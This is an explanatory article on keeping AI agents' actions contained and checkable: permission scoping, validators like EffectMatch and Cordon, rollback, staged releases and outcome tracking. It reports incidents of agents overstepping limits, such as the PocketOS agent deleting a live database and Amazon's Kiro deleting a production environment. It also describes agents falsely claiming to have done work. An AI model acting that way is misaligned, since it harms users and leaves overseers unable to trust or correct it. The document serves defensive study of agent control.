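Software that restricts an agent to what a task needs will sometimes misjudge what that is. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, measured how often this happens. The system grants a permission only if the user's department may have it, a small language model predicts from the task description that the task requires it, and company policy does not forbid the combination.

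Noyan used 600 office tasks at a fictional company and kept 100 of them for testing. Limits by department alone removed 27.9% of the available permissions, weighted by risk. Adding limits based on the model's prediction for each task increased this to 84.4%.

However, 21% of the test tasks lost at least one permission they needed, and the 84.4% includes those mistakes. With Claude Haiku 4.5 making the predictions, 11% of tasks lost a permission they needed, but the agent kept more permissions it didn't need. Neither model met the standard Noyan had set in advance, which required fewer than 10% of tasks to lose a needed permission and at least 90% precision in the permissions granted.

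When an agent lacks a permission it needs, OpenAI recommends that it pause and request more authority, preferably for a limited time. In the same guide, OpenAI warns that controls that make legitimate work difficult may push people towards tools with less supervision. If users approve nearly every request, asking more often may add delay without adding much protection.

Parkinson and colleagues propose using a budget to limit an agent's extra authority, instead of asking the user each time. The agent starts with little authority and can borrow more, up to a limit set by its owner. Borrowed authority uses up the budget for as long as the agent holds it. On the paper's suggested scale, permission to read has a weight of 1, permission to write 3 and permission to administer a system 9.

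The cost also rises as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination, such as untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send information out. The multiplier is

s = 1 / (1 − φ)

where φ is the share of the combination the agent already has. With one of the three parts the multiplier is 1.5, and with two it is 3. The software always refuses the third. The agent can see the costs, so it can choose a cheaper method or give back authority it no longer needs. This is still only a proposal, and Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that an agent has no inherent reason to save its budget.

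The objection is much weaker for some limits than for others. Restricting a coding agent to a few files may well stop it from finding a bug, because nobody knows in advance where the bug is. Keeping the PocketOS agent away from the live database would have hindered its work very little, because its task was in staging. It probably makes sense to be strict about live systems, payments and messages to outsiders, and to give agents much more freedom in a test copy that the company can throw away.

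## Can an unwanted outcome be stopped before it becomes permanent?

An unwanted outcome can sometimes be stopped if software holds the agent's changes until a validator has checked them. In the refund example, a validator could have compared the whole batch with the list of duplicate charges and found every mistake before any money moved.

### Transactions

The documentation for PostgreSQL, a widely used database, uses a payment from Alice to Bob to show why the changes in a transaction must take effect together or not at all. If the database took the money from Alice's account and crashed before crediting Bob's, the money would disappear.

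To prevent this, a program sends the command BEGIN, makes both changes and then sends COMMIT. If something goes wrong before the commit, the database rolls back the transaction, discarding both changes. Other transactions can't see either change until the commit, so a program adding up the balances of all the branches never finds the money missing.

But a transaction doesn't check whether the changes are right. *Beyond Approved Actions*, the paper on EffectMatch, reports MySQL tests in which ordinary transactions committed all 80 runs where the researchers had added or omitted a write. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) proposes treating an agent's whole task as one transaction that commits only if the task's conditions hold.

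Keeping a transaction open throughout a long task is hard. An open transaction often locks the data it uses, and an agent may work for an hour, so anyone else who needed the same records would have to wait.

### Sagas and compensation

Database researchers had this problem long before there were language-model agents. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of short ones, which they called a saga. Each step commits as soon as it finishes, so other programs can use the database in between. Each step Tᵢ also has a compensating transaction Cᵢ, which makes up for it if the saga can't be completed. If the saga fails after step j, the database has run

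T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

The compensations usually run in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones.

Other people can see a saga's steps even if it later reverses them. If the billing agent compensated for a wrong refund by charging the customer again, the customer would see both transactions and might well complain about the second.

### Undo commands written by a model

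In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) were early to propose that people should check an agent's actions after execution. They argue that it is often easier to judge a result than the code that will produce it, and compare this to tasting a cake instead of checking the recipe. They accept that checking the process may be better for something like an audit report.

The GoEX software has an undo command. For actions that can't be undone, it uses "damage confinement", which limits in advance what the agent can do. For example, a user might let an agent read emails but not send them.

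GoEX can undo a database change in two ways. It can hold the transaction open until the user decides whether to keep the change, which guarantees a clean rollback but can make other users wait. Or it can commit at once and have the model write a reverse operation, which avoids the wait but may be wrong. GoEX first tests the reverse operation on a small imitation of the database, but the model writes that too. If the model is wrong about the real database, the test may contain the same mistake.

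For web services, GoEX records which reverse operations worked. Knowing the right command may still not be enough to undo an action. Patil and colleagues point out that the command for deleting Slack messages doesn't automatically reverse sending one, because the delete command may also specify how many messages to delete.

Later systems compensate for whole tasks. *SagaLLM* (2025) applies sagas to plans carried out by several agents and saves each step's inputs, outputs and context for later compensation. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) objects that SagaLLM relies on model prompts for some of this work, so the recovery can itself go wrong. *POLAR* (2026) describes another system, STRATUS, whose undo agent keeps a stack of the actions taken and reverses them.

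Rollback is still rare in research on agents that run continuously. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of that field, found some kind of it in only 27 of 435 works.

### When undo doesn't restore everything

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for restoring a state exactly: a full record of the earlier state exists, the agent already has permission to write it back, and nobody outside has seen the change or acted on it. The paper also sorts actions into five classes.

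| Class | What recovery requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing | Running a database query that only reads |
| Restorable | Writing back a recorded state that no outsider has seen change | Editing a private file after saving a copy |
| Compensable | A known action that gives an acceptable result at a limited cost | Creating a database table, which may leave a trace after deletion |
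| Hard to recover | A person, an outside process or an unlimited amount of work | Closing a browser tab that contains an unsaved draft |
| Irreversible | No recovery is possible | Sending a message to someone outside the company |

Undoing an agent's action can itself cause damage. In one experiment, an agent edited a file and a person then edited a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy erased both edits. Merging the versions kept the person's edit, unless both edits were on the same line. In that case, the software left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

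In another experiment, an agent created a database table and someone later added a row to it. Deleting the table made the database look exactly as it had before the agent started, but it also erased that person's row. A validator that only compared the final state with the initial state would have counted this as a perfect recovery.

Version control has the same problem. Git, a common system for tracking changes to code, can go back one saved change, called a commit. If a colleague has made a commit since the agent's, this removes the colleague's commit from the branch and leaves the agent's in place. These small constructed cases show what can go wrong but not how often it does.

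A real task may also involve several systems. According to *Tracking State Footprints* (2026), coordinating rollback across the files, databases and web services that one agent uses is an open problem. If several agents are working at once, cancelling one agent's task must also leave the others' changes intact.

### Holding back a whole task

Preventing a bad change is usually safer than reversing it, but agents often need real results from one step before they can take the next. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by treating different kinds of action differently.

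In one example of how the software Atomix works, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a rental car, then sends a confirmation email. Atomix makes the bookings immediately because it can cancel them later, although the hotel charges a cancellation fee. It holds the email until the whole booking is ready to commit. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other bookings and discards the email.

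The researchers tested this on 500 runs that should not have sent an email. Atomix sent none, while a saga that relied on compensation alone sent 400. The exact rate means little because it depends on which failures the researchers chose. They ran five kinds 100 times each, and the saga failed on four of them. Two other methods that held the email back also sent none, so the benefit comes from holding the email rather than from anything special about Atomix.

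Holding actions only works if the ones that should be held are labeled correctly. When the researchers deliberately mislabeled the email, Atomix sent 300 of the 500. Such labels can be hard to agree on. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 real tools, and when Sufi reviewed a sample with an AI assistant, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft. 67 of the new ratings were more cautious.

Holding an action can also block the task. Atomix notifies the agent that the email is queued, which is fine if the email is the last step. But if the agent needs the recipient's reply to continue, it can't get one until the email is sent.

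If a task ends with two irreversible actions, software at this level can't guarantee that both happen or neither does. It has to release one first, and the other may then fail. Only the services that carry out the actions could prevent this, by agreeing on a commit procedure, which most don't offer.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to an agent's whole working environment. The software makes file changes in a shadow copy and holds outgoing messages in an outbox. The agent sees its own changes, but nobody else does until Cordon has checked everything together. For example, a cleanup command might delete a very large number of files while staying inside the folder the agent is allowed to use. Cordon counts the deletions in the shadow copy and discards them if there are too many.

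Cordon stopped the harmful change in all 45 test tasks, while adapted versions of existing defences stopped it in 14. The researchers designed the tasks around the kinds of risk that Cordon checks for, so the result mainly shows that the software works as intended.

The comparison with Git is more informative, because many programmers rely on Git to undo an agent's work. The researchers ran five failed tasks three times each and tried to recover. Cordon left no differences, and all 15 runs could continue. Git's ordinary restore command left a median of 73 differences, mostly because it ignores files that Git isn't tracking, and none of the runs could continue. After a more thorough reset and cleanup, 12 of the 15 could continue, but changed file permissions were not restored.

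When the user approved everything, Cordon raised the average time on the 45 tasks from about 26 seconds to 31, including the wait for approval.

### Invoice 4711

Cordon checks a task against general policies, and Atomix leaves it to the application to supply any check of what the changes mean. EffectMatch compares the changes with a specific approved outcome. In the main example from *Beyond Approved Actions*, a company asks an agent to mark invoice 4711 as paid. The approved outcome is

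A = {invoice 4711 status: pending → paid}

The database has a trigger, a rule that makes it do something automatically when a record changes. This one adds a notification whenever an invoice changes, so the observed outcome is

E = {invoice 4711 status: pending → paid, new notification about invoice 4711}

EffectMatch catches the notification as follows.

1. The application sets A before the agent acts.
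2. EffectMatch checks which parts of the database, and which routes out of it, the agent's command could affect.
3. It runs the command in a private transaction. The command reports success.
4. It collects a log of every write to the tables it is watching, including writes by triggers. Some triggers normally wait until the commit, so EffectMatch makes them run early.
5. It compares the log with A and finds the notification.
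6. It rolls back the transaction, so the invoice is still pending and there is no notification.
7. It saves the decision, and later tasks that depend on the payment don't start.

There are three possible verdicts.

| Verdict | Condition | What happens if the changes are still on hold |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | E is complete and E = A | EffectMatch commits them |
| Diverged | E is complete and E ≠ A | EffectMatch discards them |
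| Indeterminate | EffectMatch can't establish that E is complete | EffectMatch discards them |

Even an exact result must pass a last check that the approval is still valid and that nothing relevant has changed since the comparison.

In this case, the company loses the change it wanted along with the unwanted one. If the notification is acceptable, the company should add it to A and try again. If A omits routine effects like this one, the application will block a lot of good work.

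A and E can contain the same change more than once, so two identical refunds don't match an approval for one. The comparison also has to be detailed enough for the task. Counting writes to each table catches the notification, but it can't distinguish two imports of 200 customers that differ only in one customer's name. For such tasks, EffectMatch also compares the values.

### Has the validator seen every change?

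A validator's log that contains no notification doesn't prove there was none, because the log may be incomplete. Counting its entries can't show whether it is. EffectMatch therefore checks, before running a command, that every route by which the command could make a lasting change or send something out is either observed or blocked. If it finds a route it can't classify, it doesn't run the command.

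Many ordinary setups would fail this standard. In the PocketOS case, a validator that monitored only the staging environment would have missed the deletion of the live database.

Undo features also detect only some changes. According to Anthropic's documentation, the rewind feature in its coding agent, Claude Code, restores files the agent edited directly but not files changed by commands it ran. A validator that relied on the same records would have to return "indeterminate" after almost any command that could change a file. Cordon may also miss changes when it runs a command, because its snapshots leave out some folders that change often, including the one where Git keeps its data.

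To test how much completeness matters, the researchers left the extra write out of E. The incomplete list then matched A, and the faulty result was committed in all 20 runs. With the complete list, EffectMatch rejected the faulty result all 20 times.

In the database tests, EffectMatch monitored 11 to 13 tables, including some the task had no reason to change. It assumes that no administrator changes the database's functions during the check. It can't detect downstream effects that depend on what a person does after reading a notification.

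### One approval, one execution

An outcome can match the approval and still be wrong, because the approval may be out of date or already used. If a company approves a payment to a vendor and then learns that the vendor is fraudulent, the payment still matches the approval, but the company no longer wants to make it. If the agent makes a payment, the reply confirming it is lost, and the agent pays again, the second payment also matches the approval.

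EffectMatch ties each approval to the current state of the task, the current version of the plan and a single attempt. It marks the approval as used just before that attempt could change anything. If the program then crashes, a retry needs a new approval. This is inconvenient if the first attempt did nothing, but much better than risking a duplicate payment.

The researchers tested 45 cases in which the result was right but the approval belonged to a different execution. EffectMatch rejected all 45, but accepted them all when the researchers switched off the checks that tie an approval to one execution and its starting state.

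The final permission to commit also has to apply to the exact result that EffectMatch checked. In another test, EffectMatch checked an invoice marked "paid", and the researchers then replaced it with a version marked "cancelled". EffectMatch rejected the swap in all 20 runs. Without the checks that tie the permission to one version, it committed the cancelled invoice every time.

*UndoBench* (2026) tests how agents handle lost replies, a common problem in distributed systems. Each of its 12 workflows fails after a change has taken effect but before the agent receives confirmation. Some of the services can detect a repeated request. For example, the international wire transfer service accepts an idempotency key, a label that stays the same when the agent retries. Others, such as the urgent pager alert service, have no such protection, so a retry may alert someone twice.

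### What can be promised for different systems?

EffectMatch can only stop a change in advance if the system it is changing cooperates. The paper distinguishes three kinds of system.

| System | How EffectMatch controls it | What it can promise |
|---|---|---|
| Can hold changes, such as a database or a service with drafts | Checks the changes before the commit | A change that doesn't match the approval never becomes permanent |
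| Can't hold changes, but sits behind a gateway that handles every request | Builds each request from A and adds an idempotency key | The agent can't add anything to the request, but EffectMatch finds unexpected effects in the service only afterwards |
| Allows neither | Restricts the requests that pass through its own software and looks at the evidence afterwards | Dependent tasks stop if the result is wrong or unclear, but the change itself remains |

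A gateway can make sure that a payment request has the right amount and recipient, but it can't control what the payment company's software does next. It can only read the result afterward, so it's easy to overestimate what a gateway guarantees about the systems behind it.

The researchers tested this on GitHub issues. After each change to an issue, EffectMatch fetched five fields, such as the title and the text, and compared them with the expected values. It detected all 40 cases in which the researchers had changed the title separately, and stopped the next step. But the comparison couldn't show whether the agent or somebody else had changed the title, and the new title stayed in place.

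A company that wants the strongest guarantee against permanent unwanted outcomes should, wherever possible, have agents work in systems that can hold changes until they are checked. For an email, the agent could save a draft for the validator to check and send.

### Catching injected errors

The main tests used tasks from shopping, customer support and travel. For 12 of them, the researchers worked out the approved outcome in advance from the request, the initial data and the business rules. They then replayed a correct series of tool calls. In some runs, they introduced a fault by leaving out a write, repeating one, altering a value such as a refund, or changing an unrelated email address.

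These faults produced a wrong result in 117 runs, and EffectMatch rejected all 117. It also kept the results of all 36 runs without a fault. Of the two simpler methods used for comparison, one committed whatever the calls produced, and the other discarded the result if any tool reported an error. Both committed all 117 wrong results because none of the faults behind those results caused an error message.

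A larger test ran each of 206 tasks three times without a fault, three times with a missing write and three times with a repeated write.

| Test | Commit everything | Reject on any tool error | EffectMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 tasks: wrong results committed, of 117 | 117 | 117 | 0 |
| 206 tasks: correct results kept, of 618 runs without a fault | 618 | 597 | 618 |
| 206 tasks: wrong results committed, of 492 | 492 | 276 | 0 |

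Rejecting every run with an error discarded 21 correct runs, because agents often recover from errors. For instance, a tool may refuse a request because a detail is missing, and the agent then supplies the detail and finishes the job.

A repeated write doesn't always lead to a wrong outcome. On the 12 tasks, 27 of the 36 runs with a repeated write still ended in the right state, and EffectMatch kept all 27. Rejecting every run that had an error lost 12 of them.

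These perfect scores are weaker evidence than they look. Once EffectMatch has the right A and a complete E, finding a difference between them is straightforward, so any misses would have pointed to a bug. The 117 runs were only 39 cases, each run three times. For the 206 tasks, the approved outcome was saved from a correct run, so another correct run was very likely to match it. The tests show that the software works when it has a good approved outcome, but they don't measure how often real agents make the mistakes it catches.

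According to the EffectMatch paper, an ordinary check inside the transaction could also reject the extra notification if it had the same approved outcome and complete list of changes.

### Pairs that look the same in advance

In another test, the researchers made 38 pairs of operations. The two operations in each pair looked identical before they ran, but one had a hidden effect that nobody had approved. GPT-5.6 Sol had to decide which operations to allow using only the information available beforehand. It allowed 8 of the 38 operations that had no unapproved effect. For each of the other 30, it either refused or asked for someone else to decide.

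A judge that sees the same information for both members of a pair has to treat them the same way. If it allows x of the clean operations, it also allows the x harmful ones paired with them, and it stops the other 38 − x. Its correct decisions therefore add up to

x + (38 − x) = 38

out of 76, whatever x is. A more capable model could not do better with this information. With the changes on hold and a full list of them, a validator can get all 76 right.

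The researchers designed the pairs to be indistinguishable, so this is a limit on what any advance check can achieve in such cases, not an estimate of how common those cases are. A model that knew about the trigger could have predicted the notification.

Rules about individual calls can also miss unwanted effects. On three database tasks, a rule written for AgentSpec, an existing tool for controlling agents, blocked all 9 commands that openly wrote to the wrong table. EffectMatch stopped all 27 runs in which a trigger caused the problem, but the AgentSpec rule missed every one because the command itself hadn't changed.

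### After a crash

A saved decision is useful only if it remains available after the program that made it stops. To test this, the researchers replayed 18 tasks in six ways, five times each, and stopped the program at different moments. Two new programs then checked whether dependent work could start.

If the crash came while the changes were still on hold, nothing became permanent and no further work started. If it came after EffectMatch had saved both the result and its decision, work continued normally. For a short period in between, the result was already permanent but the decision wasn't. All 90 runs that crashed then had the correct result, but dependent work stayed blocked until someone could investigate.

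That makes sense for payments, where continuing by mistake is expensive. For less important work, a company might prefer software that can rebuild the missing decision from the database.

Similarly, if Cordon crashes after sending a message, it doesn't send the message again unless it has evidence that the first attempt failed.

### How much time does checking add?

On the same 18 tasks, EffectMatch added a median of 1.08 milliseconds. This made the operations take about 4.35 times as long, but they had taken less than a millisecond without it. Checking the observation boundary of a PostgreSQL database raised the median time for one operation from about 13 to 29 milliseconds. Most users wouldn't notice either delay, since a single call to a language model often takes seconds.

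Making other people wait could be a bigger problem. EffectMatch locks the database tables it is monitoring until it commits the changes or rolls them back. This hardly matters for a few milliseconds, but it would if the tables stayed locked until a manager approved the result. For long tasks, it may be better to work on a private copy and check before saving that the original hasn't changed.

### Live agents made no mistakes to catch

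All the tests of wrong results used faults that the researchers had inserted. They also ran real agents on six of the tasks in a simulated business. Three setups, two using a DeepSeek model and one using GPT-5.6 Sol, attempted each of these tasks three times with EffectMatch and three times without it.

All 108 runs produced the right result, so EffectMatch never had a real mistake to catch. The runs did test whether the software interferes with correct work, and at first it failed to save the result in three of its 54 runs. This happened because a DeepSeek agent filled a shopping cart correctly but didn't call the tool that marks a task as finished. The researchers then made the software start the final check by itself, and all three runs succeeded when repeated.

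A more useful test would give agents tasks hard enough that they sometimes fail by themselves, then measure how many of their mistakes EffectMatch stops and how much correct work it blocks.

### Who writes the approved outcome?

The agent can't write the approved outcome itself, because if it misunderstood the request, the same mistake would appear in both A and E. In the tests, the researchers wrote the rules for each task by hand.

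One customer had ordered a phone and a phone case and wanted to cancel whatever had not shipped. The phone had already arrived. The approved outcome cancels only the case, refunds its $35 price to the original payment methods and marks the order as partly cancelled. Everything else must stay the same. A refund of $36 would fail the comparison even if the agent cancelled the right item.

A rule like this can be reused for any order to determine which items can still be cancelled and how much to refund. Much of the logic may already exist in the shop's software. Like target states for benchmarks, though, such a rule is worth writing only for tasks that recur.

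The choice of tasks also creates a selection effect. The researchers chose tasks for which they could work out the answer and left out requests with unresolved choices or missing consent. They implemented three tasks from a public set of 21 database tasks. Most of the others needed additional setup or asked for something other than data changes, such as new functions or access rules.

Even among those three, one was ambiguous. Its detailed instructions add two employees and delete one, which leaves nine, but according to its last sentence there should be ten. The researchers decided on nine. If the person who wrote the request had meant ten, EffectMatch would have blocked the right result and approved the wrong one.

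## How are later consequences in other systems assessed?

A billing agent refunded 3 customers twice, and a fraud rule suspended their accounts that night, after the agent had finished. A validator that compared the database before and right after the task would have found the duplicate refunds but not the suspensions, which hadn't happened yet.

The delayed effects of scheduled jobs are probably the easiest to foresee, because someone has written down when the jobs run. Other delayed effects depend on what people or other agents do with the result. Another agent may copy a wrong figure from a report, or a customer may spend a mistaken refund. In the PocketOS case, much of the harm came the day after the deletion, when customers arrived to collect their cars.

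Code can also contain a fault that stays hidden until conditions change. *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) summarises Microsoft's account of a recent case. In July, Microsoft released a fix for the servers that sit in front of Microsoft 365, its office software. The fix had a bug that made the servers lock up under a certain type of load. The fix ran worldwide for over three months before the outage of 13 November, when the email program Outlook was down for most of the day. Microsoft said that AI agents had nothing to do with the outage, but code from an agent could fail in the same way.

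### Finding what reads the changed data

Dependency tracing starts from the records a task changed and looks for everything that uses them. If C is the set of changed records, the search goes

R₀ = C

Rₙ₊₁ = Rₙ ∪ next(Rₙ)

where next(Rₙ) is every job, report or record that takes input from something in Rₙ. The search stops when a round adds nothing new.

Tracing shows what a change could affect, which is usually far more than it does affect. In the refund example, the first round finds the automatic email and the fraud rule, which both read the refunds. The second round finds the accounts that the fraud rule can suspend. The agent paid 43 different customers, so this round lists 43 accounts, although the rule suspended only 3.

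The map of which systems read which data can come from the code or from logs of past reads. Logs from the last month can miss a tax report that runs once a year. The code would include that report, but also jobs that nobody uses any more. Neither source covers an accountant who copies the refund total into a private spreadsheet, so a short list of dependents may only mean that the map is incomplete.

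After a failure, the same map helps an operator trace the damage back to the change that caused it. SecureFlag, a company that trains programmers in security, recommends keeping logs with a clear lineage for this reason. Software such as EffectMatch can also use a map made in advance to determine which tasks to hold until someone has confirmed the outcome.

### When the next reader is another agent

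If another agent reads a wrong result, it may act on that result before a person notices. OWASP (2025), a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, includes this in its top ten for AI agents as "cascading failures". *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides about the list, defines the category as a single fault or malicious event that spreads across linked agents, with each automatic action adding to the harm.

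The slides give an example in which a company's own defence agents cause an outage without any attacker. An agent that watches the company's network mistakes harmless traffic for a coordinated attack and raises an alert. Other defence agents treat the alert as reliable and follow their automated procedures, which shut down systems and cut off parts of the network.

A validator might easily pass the first agent's task, because the only change is one new alert and raising alerts is that agent's job. The defence agents also followed their procedures for an attack. To catch the mistake, someone has to check whether the alert is true before the other agents rely on it.

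A simplified model shows how much such a check could help. Suppose each agent passes its output to m others, each of which accepts an error with probability q. A check at each handover stops a share c of the errors. The average number of new agents that each affected agent misleads is

m × q × (1 − c)

With m = 4, q = 0.5 and no check, the number of newly misled agents doubles at every step and reaches 32 at the fifth. If a check stops 60% of errors, each misled agent misleads only 0.8 others on average, and the error tends to die out after reaching about 5 agents in total, including the first. So an imperfect check can still prevent a large cascade. The model assumes that agents accept or reject an error independently, which is optimistic if they all run on the same language model.

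Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, warns in its guidance on multi-agent systems that agents can reinforce one another's errors as well as pass them on, and that a system made up of safe agents is not necessarily safe. According to Adversa AI, a security company, ordinary software often limits the spread of errors better than agent systems do because it has circuit breakers, which cut off a failing component. A circuit breaker that looks for crashes won't react when an agent produces a wrong answer in fluent English.

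There is less evidence for cascading failures than for some other categories on the list. In the post that launched the list, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) write that these risks are not theoretical and name a real incident for six of the ten categories, but not for cascading failures.

### Simulating an action before taking it

Once tracing has found the fraud rule, the company can run the rule on a copy of its accounts with the proposed refunds added. The test would have picked out the 3 accounts before anyone was suspended. The copy has to be isolated, or the test might send real emails to customers.

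Companies can't always copy the systems an agent uses. *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2024) introduced ToolEmu, which replaces the real tools with a language model. When the agent requests a bank transfer, for example, GPT-4 writes the reply that a bank's software might give. A second model then checks the trace for harm. Human reviewers judged that 68.8% of the failures found this way could really happen. Testing agents in dangerous situations took much less work with ToolEmu, because testers didn't have to build the systems the agent uses.

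Later researchers used simulation to help agents choose what to do. In WebDreamer (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a model predicts where each possible action on a website would lead, and the agent takes the action with the best predicted result.

A model that simulates tools can reproduce how banks and websites usually behave, but it can miss rules specific to one company, such as suspending any account with two refunds. It may also predict consequences that would never happen. Running the company's real rules on a copy of its system therefore gives better evidence where possible, and a model is more useful for suggesting what to check. Neither method is a reliable way to predict what a customer will do after reading an email.

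SecureFlag suggests that a company can also use an isolated copy to decide whether to give an agent wider permissions. The company replays the agent's recent actions under the new rules and refuses the change if the possible damage exceeds a set limit. This tests the agent on its actual work, but only on situations that have already come up.

### Releasing to a small share first

A staged release applies a change to a small share of users or records, watches the results for a set period, and continues only if nothing has gone wrong. If the billing agent had refunded 5 customers and waited overnight, a mistake in those refunds would have affected at most 5 people.

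But a small first group can easily miss a rare problem. Only 3 of the 43 customers received two refunds. If the company had chosen 5 customers at random, the chance of including at least one of those 3 would have been about 32%. Otherwise, the fraud rule would have suspended nobody on the first night, and the company would have gone ahead.

For software with many users, the waiting time depends on how rare the problem is. If a change breaks 1 session in 1,000, the chance that nobody has hit the problem after n sessions is

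(1 − 0.001)ⁿ

This falls to 5% only after about 3,000 sessions. A gradual loss of quality is also hard to detect. A company needs about 2,900 attempts with each version to distinguish a success rate of 80% from one of 77% by the usual statistical standards.

InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic's tests for Claude Code, its coding agent, were too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality caused by changes to the model's instructions. A separate bug appeared only in sessions that users had left idle. Many employees weren't using the public version, so their own experience didn't reveal the problems.

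Anthropic writes that the stale-session bug passed several human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. An unrelated change in how the software displayed the model's thinking hid the bug in most command-line sessions. The company took over a week to find and confirm the cause. The bug would be just as hard to find whether a person or an agent had written the code.

After these problems, Anthropic said it would introduce gradual rollouts and "soak periods", during which a new version runs for a while before wider release. It also said that more employees would use the exact public version. A soak period is of little use if the first users aren't running the version everyone else will get.

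A company also has to decide what to measure during the wait. Crashes are easy to count, but counting them would have missed some of what users noticed here. Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that the agent had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing first. InfoQ notes that Anthropic's account doesn't confirm every claim in the analysis, although the symptoms match closely.

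Some actions can't be staged at all. An agent that signs one contract or deletes one database has no smaller version to try first.

### Was the result kept?

The simplest late check is to see whether people kept the agent's work. GitHub does this in detail for its agentic workflows, which are automated jobs in which an agent works on a code repository. The workflow's designer decides which actions the agent may take, such as opening a pull request or adding a label. Software later looks up each affected object and assigns the action one of eight states defined in GitHub's *Outcomes*.

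| State | What the later check found |
|---|---|
| Accepted | People merged, kept or completed the result |
| Rejected | Someone undid, closed, removed or refused it |
| Pending | The result exists, but nobody has settled it yet |
| Ignored | The action ended without its expected effect, such as a job that never ran |
| Lifecycle | The workflow removed the result itself as part of its normal operation |
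| Lifecycle close | A housekeeping bot closed the issue or pull request, and no visible person has reopened it |
| Unknown | Evidence is missing, or GitHub has no adequate rule for this action |
| Error | The check itself failed |

Neither the agent's own account nor the mere existence of its output counts as evidence of acceptance. An open pull request therefore stays pending, and an action that can't be verified through GitHub stays unknown. Dashboards that count every action without an error as a success would misclassify many of these.

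What "accepted" means depends on the action.

| What the agent did | When GitHub counts it as accepted | What this leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Opened a pull request | Someone merged it | Whether the code fails later |
| Opened an issue | Someone closed it as completed | Whether the work was worth doing |
| Added a comment | Someone replied or reacted | Whether they found it useful |
| Added a label | The label is still there | Whether anyone has looked at it |
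| Edited an issue | The edit still matches the current text | Whether the edit was correct |

Acceptance of a pull request shows at least that someone with the authority to merge it did so, while acceptance of a label may show only that nobody cared enough to remove it. Acceptance is also weak evidence about later consequences. A pull request remains "merged" on GitHub even if another pull request reverses its changes a month later, and Microsoft's faulty fix would have looked accepted from July to November.

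A project may reject a good pull request because its plans have changed, or because one reviewer is stricter than another, as in METR's study. GitHub also can't detect whether the person who accepted a change relied on an AI agent to review it.

GitHub describes each evaluation as a snapshot. It recommends waiting for a period suited to the type of action, then checking again while results are pending. When someone combines checks from different dates, a later rejection replaces an earlier acceptance. The check doesn't repeat automatically, so a team that runs it only once will keep the early result.

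GitHub uses the results to calculate the cost of AI processing per accepted outcome. This is more informative than cost alone, because a workflow can become cheaper by doing less useful work. GitHub acknowledges that the scheme doesn't rank results by value, so ten accepted spelling corrections count ten times as much as one accepted repair to the payment system.

### What would have happened without the agent?

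A failure that follows an agent's change may have another cause. The effect of the change is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe directly. The fraud rule explains the 3 suspended accounts, because it suspends accounts that receive two refunds. If complaints also rise that week, the company would need a comparison group to judge whether the change caused the rise. In a staged release, the customers who haven't yet had the change can serve as that group.

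People can also agree on what happened but disagree about the cause. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system* reports on a 13-hour outage of a cost management service at Amazon Web Services in December 2025. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make certain changes, and it chose to delete and recreate the environment. Amazon blames misconfigured access controls and says any tool or manual action could have caused the same problem.

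Amazon's argument is a good reason to fix the access controls, but it doesn't show that an engineer with the same access would have deleted the environment. A company needs to know whether an engineer would have done so when it decides how far to trust the agent. A senior employee quoted in the report called the outages involving Amazon's AI tools "small but entirely foreseeable".

The causal chain from an AI system to a failure can be even longer. *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) describes IT teams rushing to fix security flaws that AI had found, and some of the fixes then caused system failures. Without the AI's discovery, those failures would probably not have happened when they did, but the flaws would have remained open and an attacker might have found them. Blaming the discovery for the failures without considering the attack it may have prevented would lead to the wrong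 conclusion about whether to keep looking for flaws.

There is little good data on how often agents' changes cause later failures. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) covers a report suggesting that four in five organisations have had outages because of AI code. That figure counts a company with one outage after thousands of changes the same as one with an outage every week. It also doesn't show how many outages the same organisations would have had if people had written all the code.

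### When to stop watching

No observation period is long enough to catch every fault. A validator that watched Microsoft's fix for 30 or even 90 days would have reported no problem. Watching for longer also makes it harder to attribute a failure, because other people keep making changes that could explain it.

A sensible minimum for monitoring is one full cycle of every scheduled job that reads the changed data. For the refunds, this means at least one night for the fraud rule and perhaps until the end of the month for the accounts. For code, monitoring should cover at least one busy period. Beyond that, the company has to weigh the effort of watching against the harm that could still occur, so a change to the payment system deserves longer monitoring than a new label on an issue.

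If the company keeps the trace and a record of the earlier state after monitoring ends, someone can still connect a failure in November with a change in July. The validator should also record how long it monitored and what it checked, since "no problem found in 30 days" remains true even if the code fails on day 100.

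## What can a correct end state hide?

Some failures leave no trace in the final records, so monitoring those records later can't find them. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer who reports an unauthorised transaction to a bank. The bank wants the report confirmed in writing, and US rules require it to tell the customer this at the time and give the address. One agent does so and files the dispute. Another files the same dispute without mentioning the written confirmation. The two records are identical, but the second customer doesn't know to send a letter.

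The main objection to judging a task by its result alone is that the database can be correct even if the agent skipped a required check, misinformed the customer or claimed to have done something it never did.

### Reading, writing and communicating

In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) call a run like this a "corrupt success". Their method, procedure-aware evaluation, sorts an agent's actions into reads, writes and communications (messages to the user). Comparing databases covers only the writes, so the method also checks the messages.

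It has four tests of "procedural integrity".

| Test | What has to agree | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Policy compliance | The agent's actions and the rules | Mistral-Large-3 changed a flight's destination, which the airline doesn't allow |
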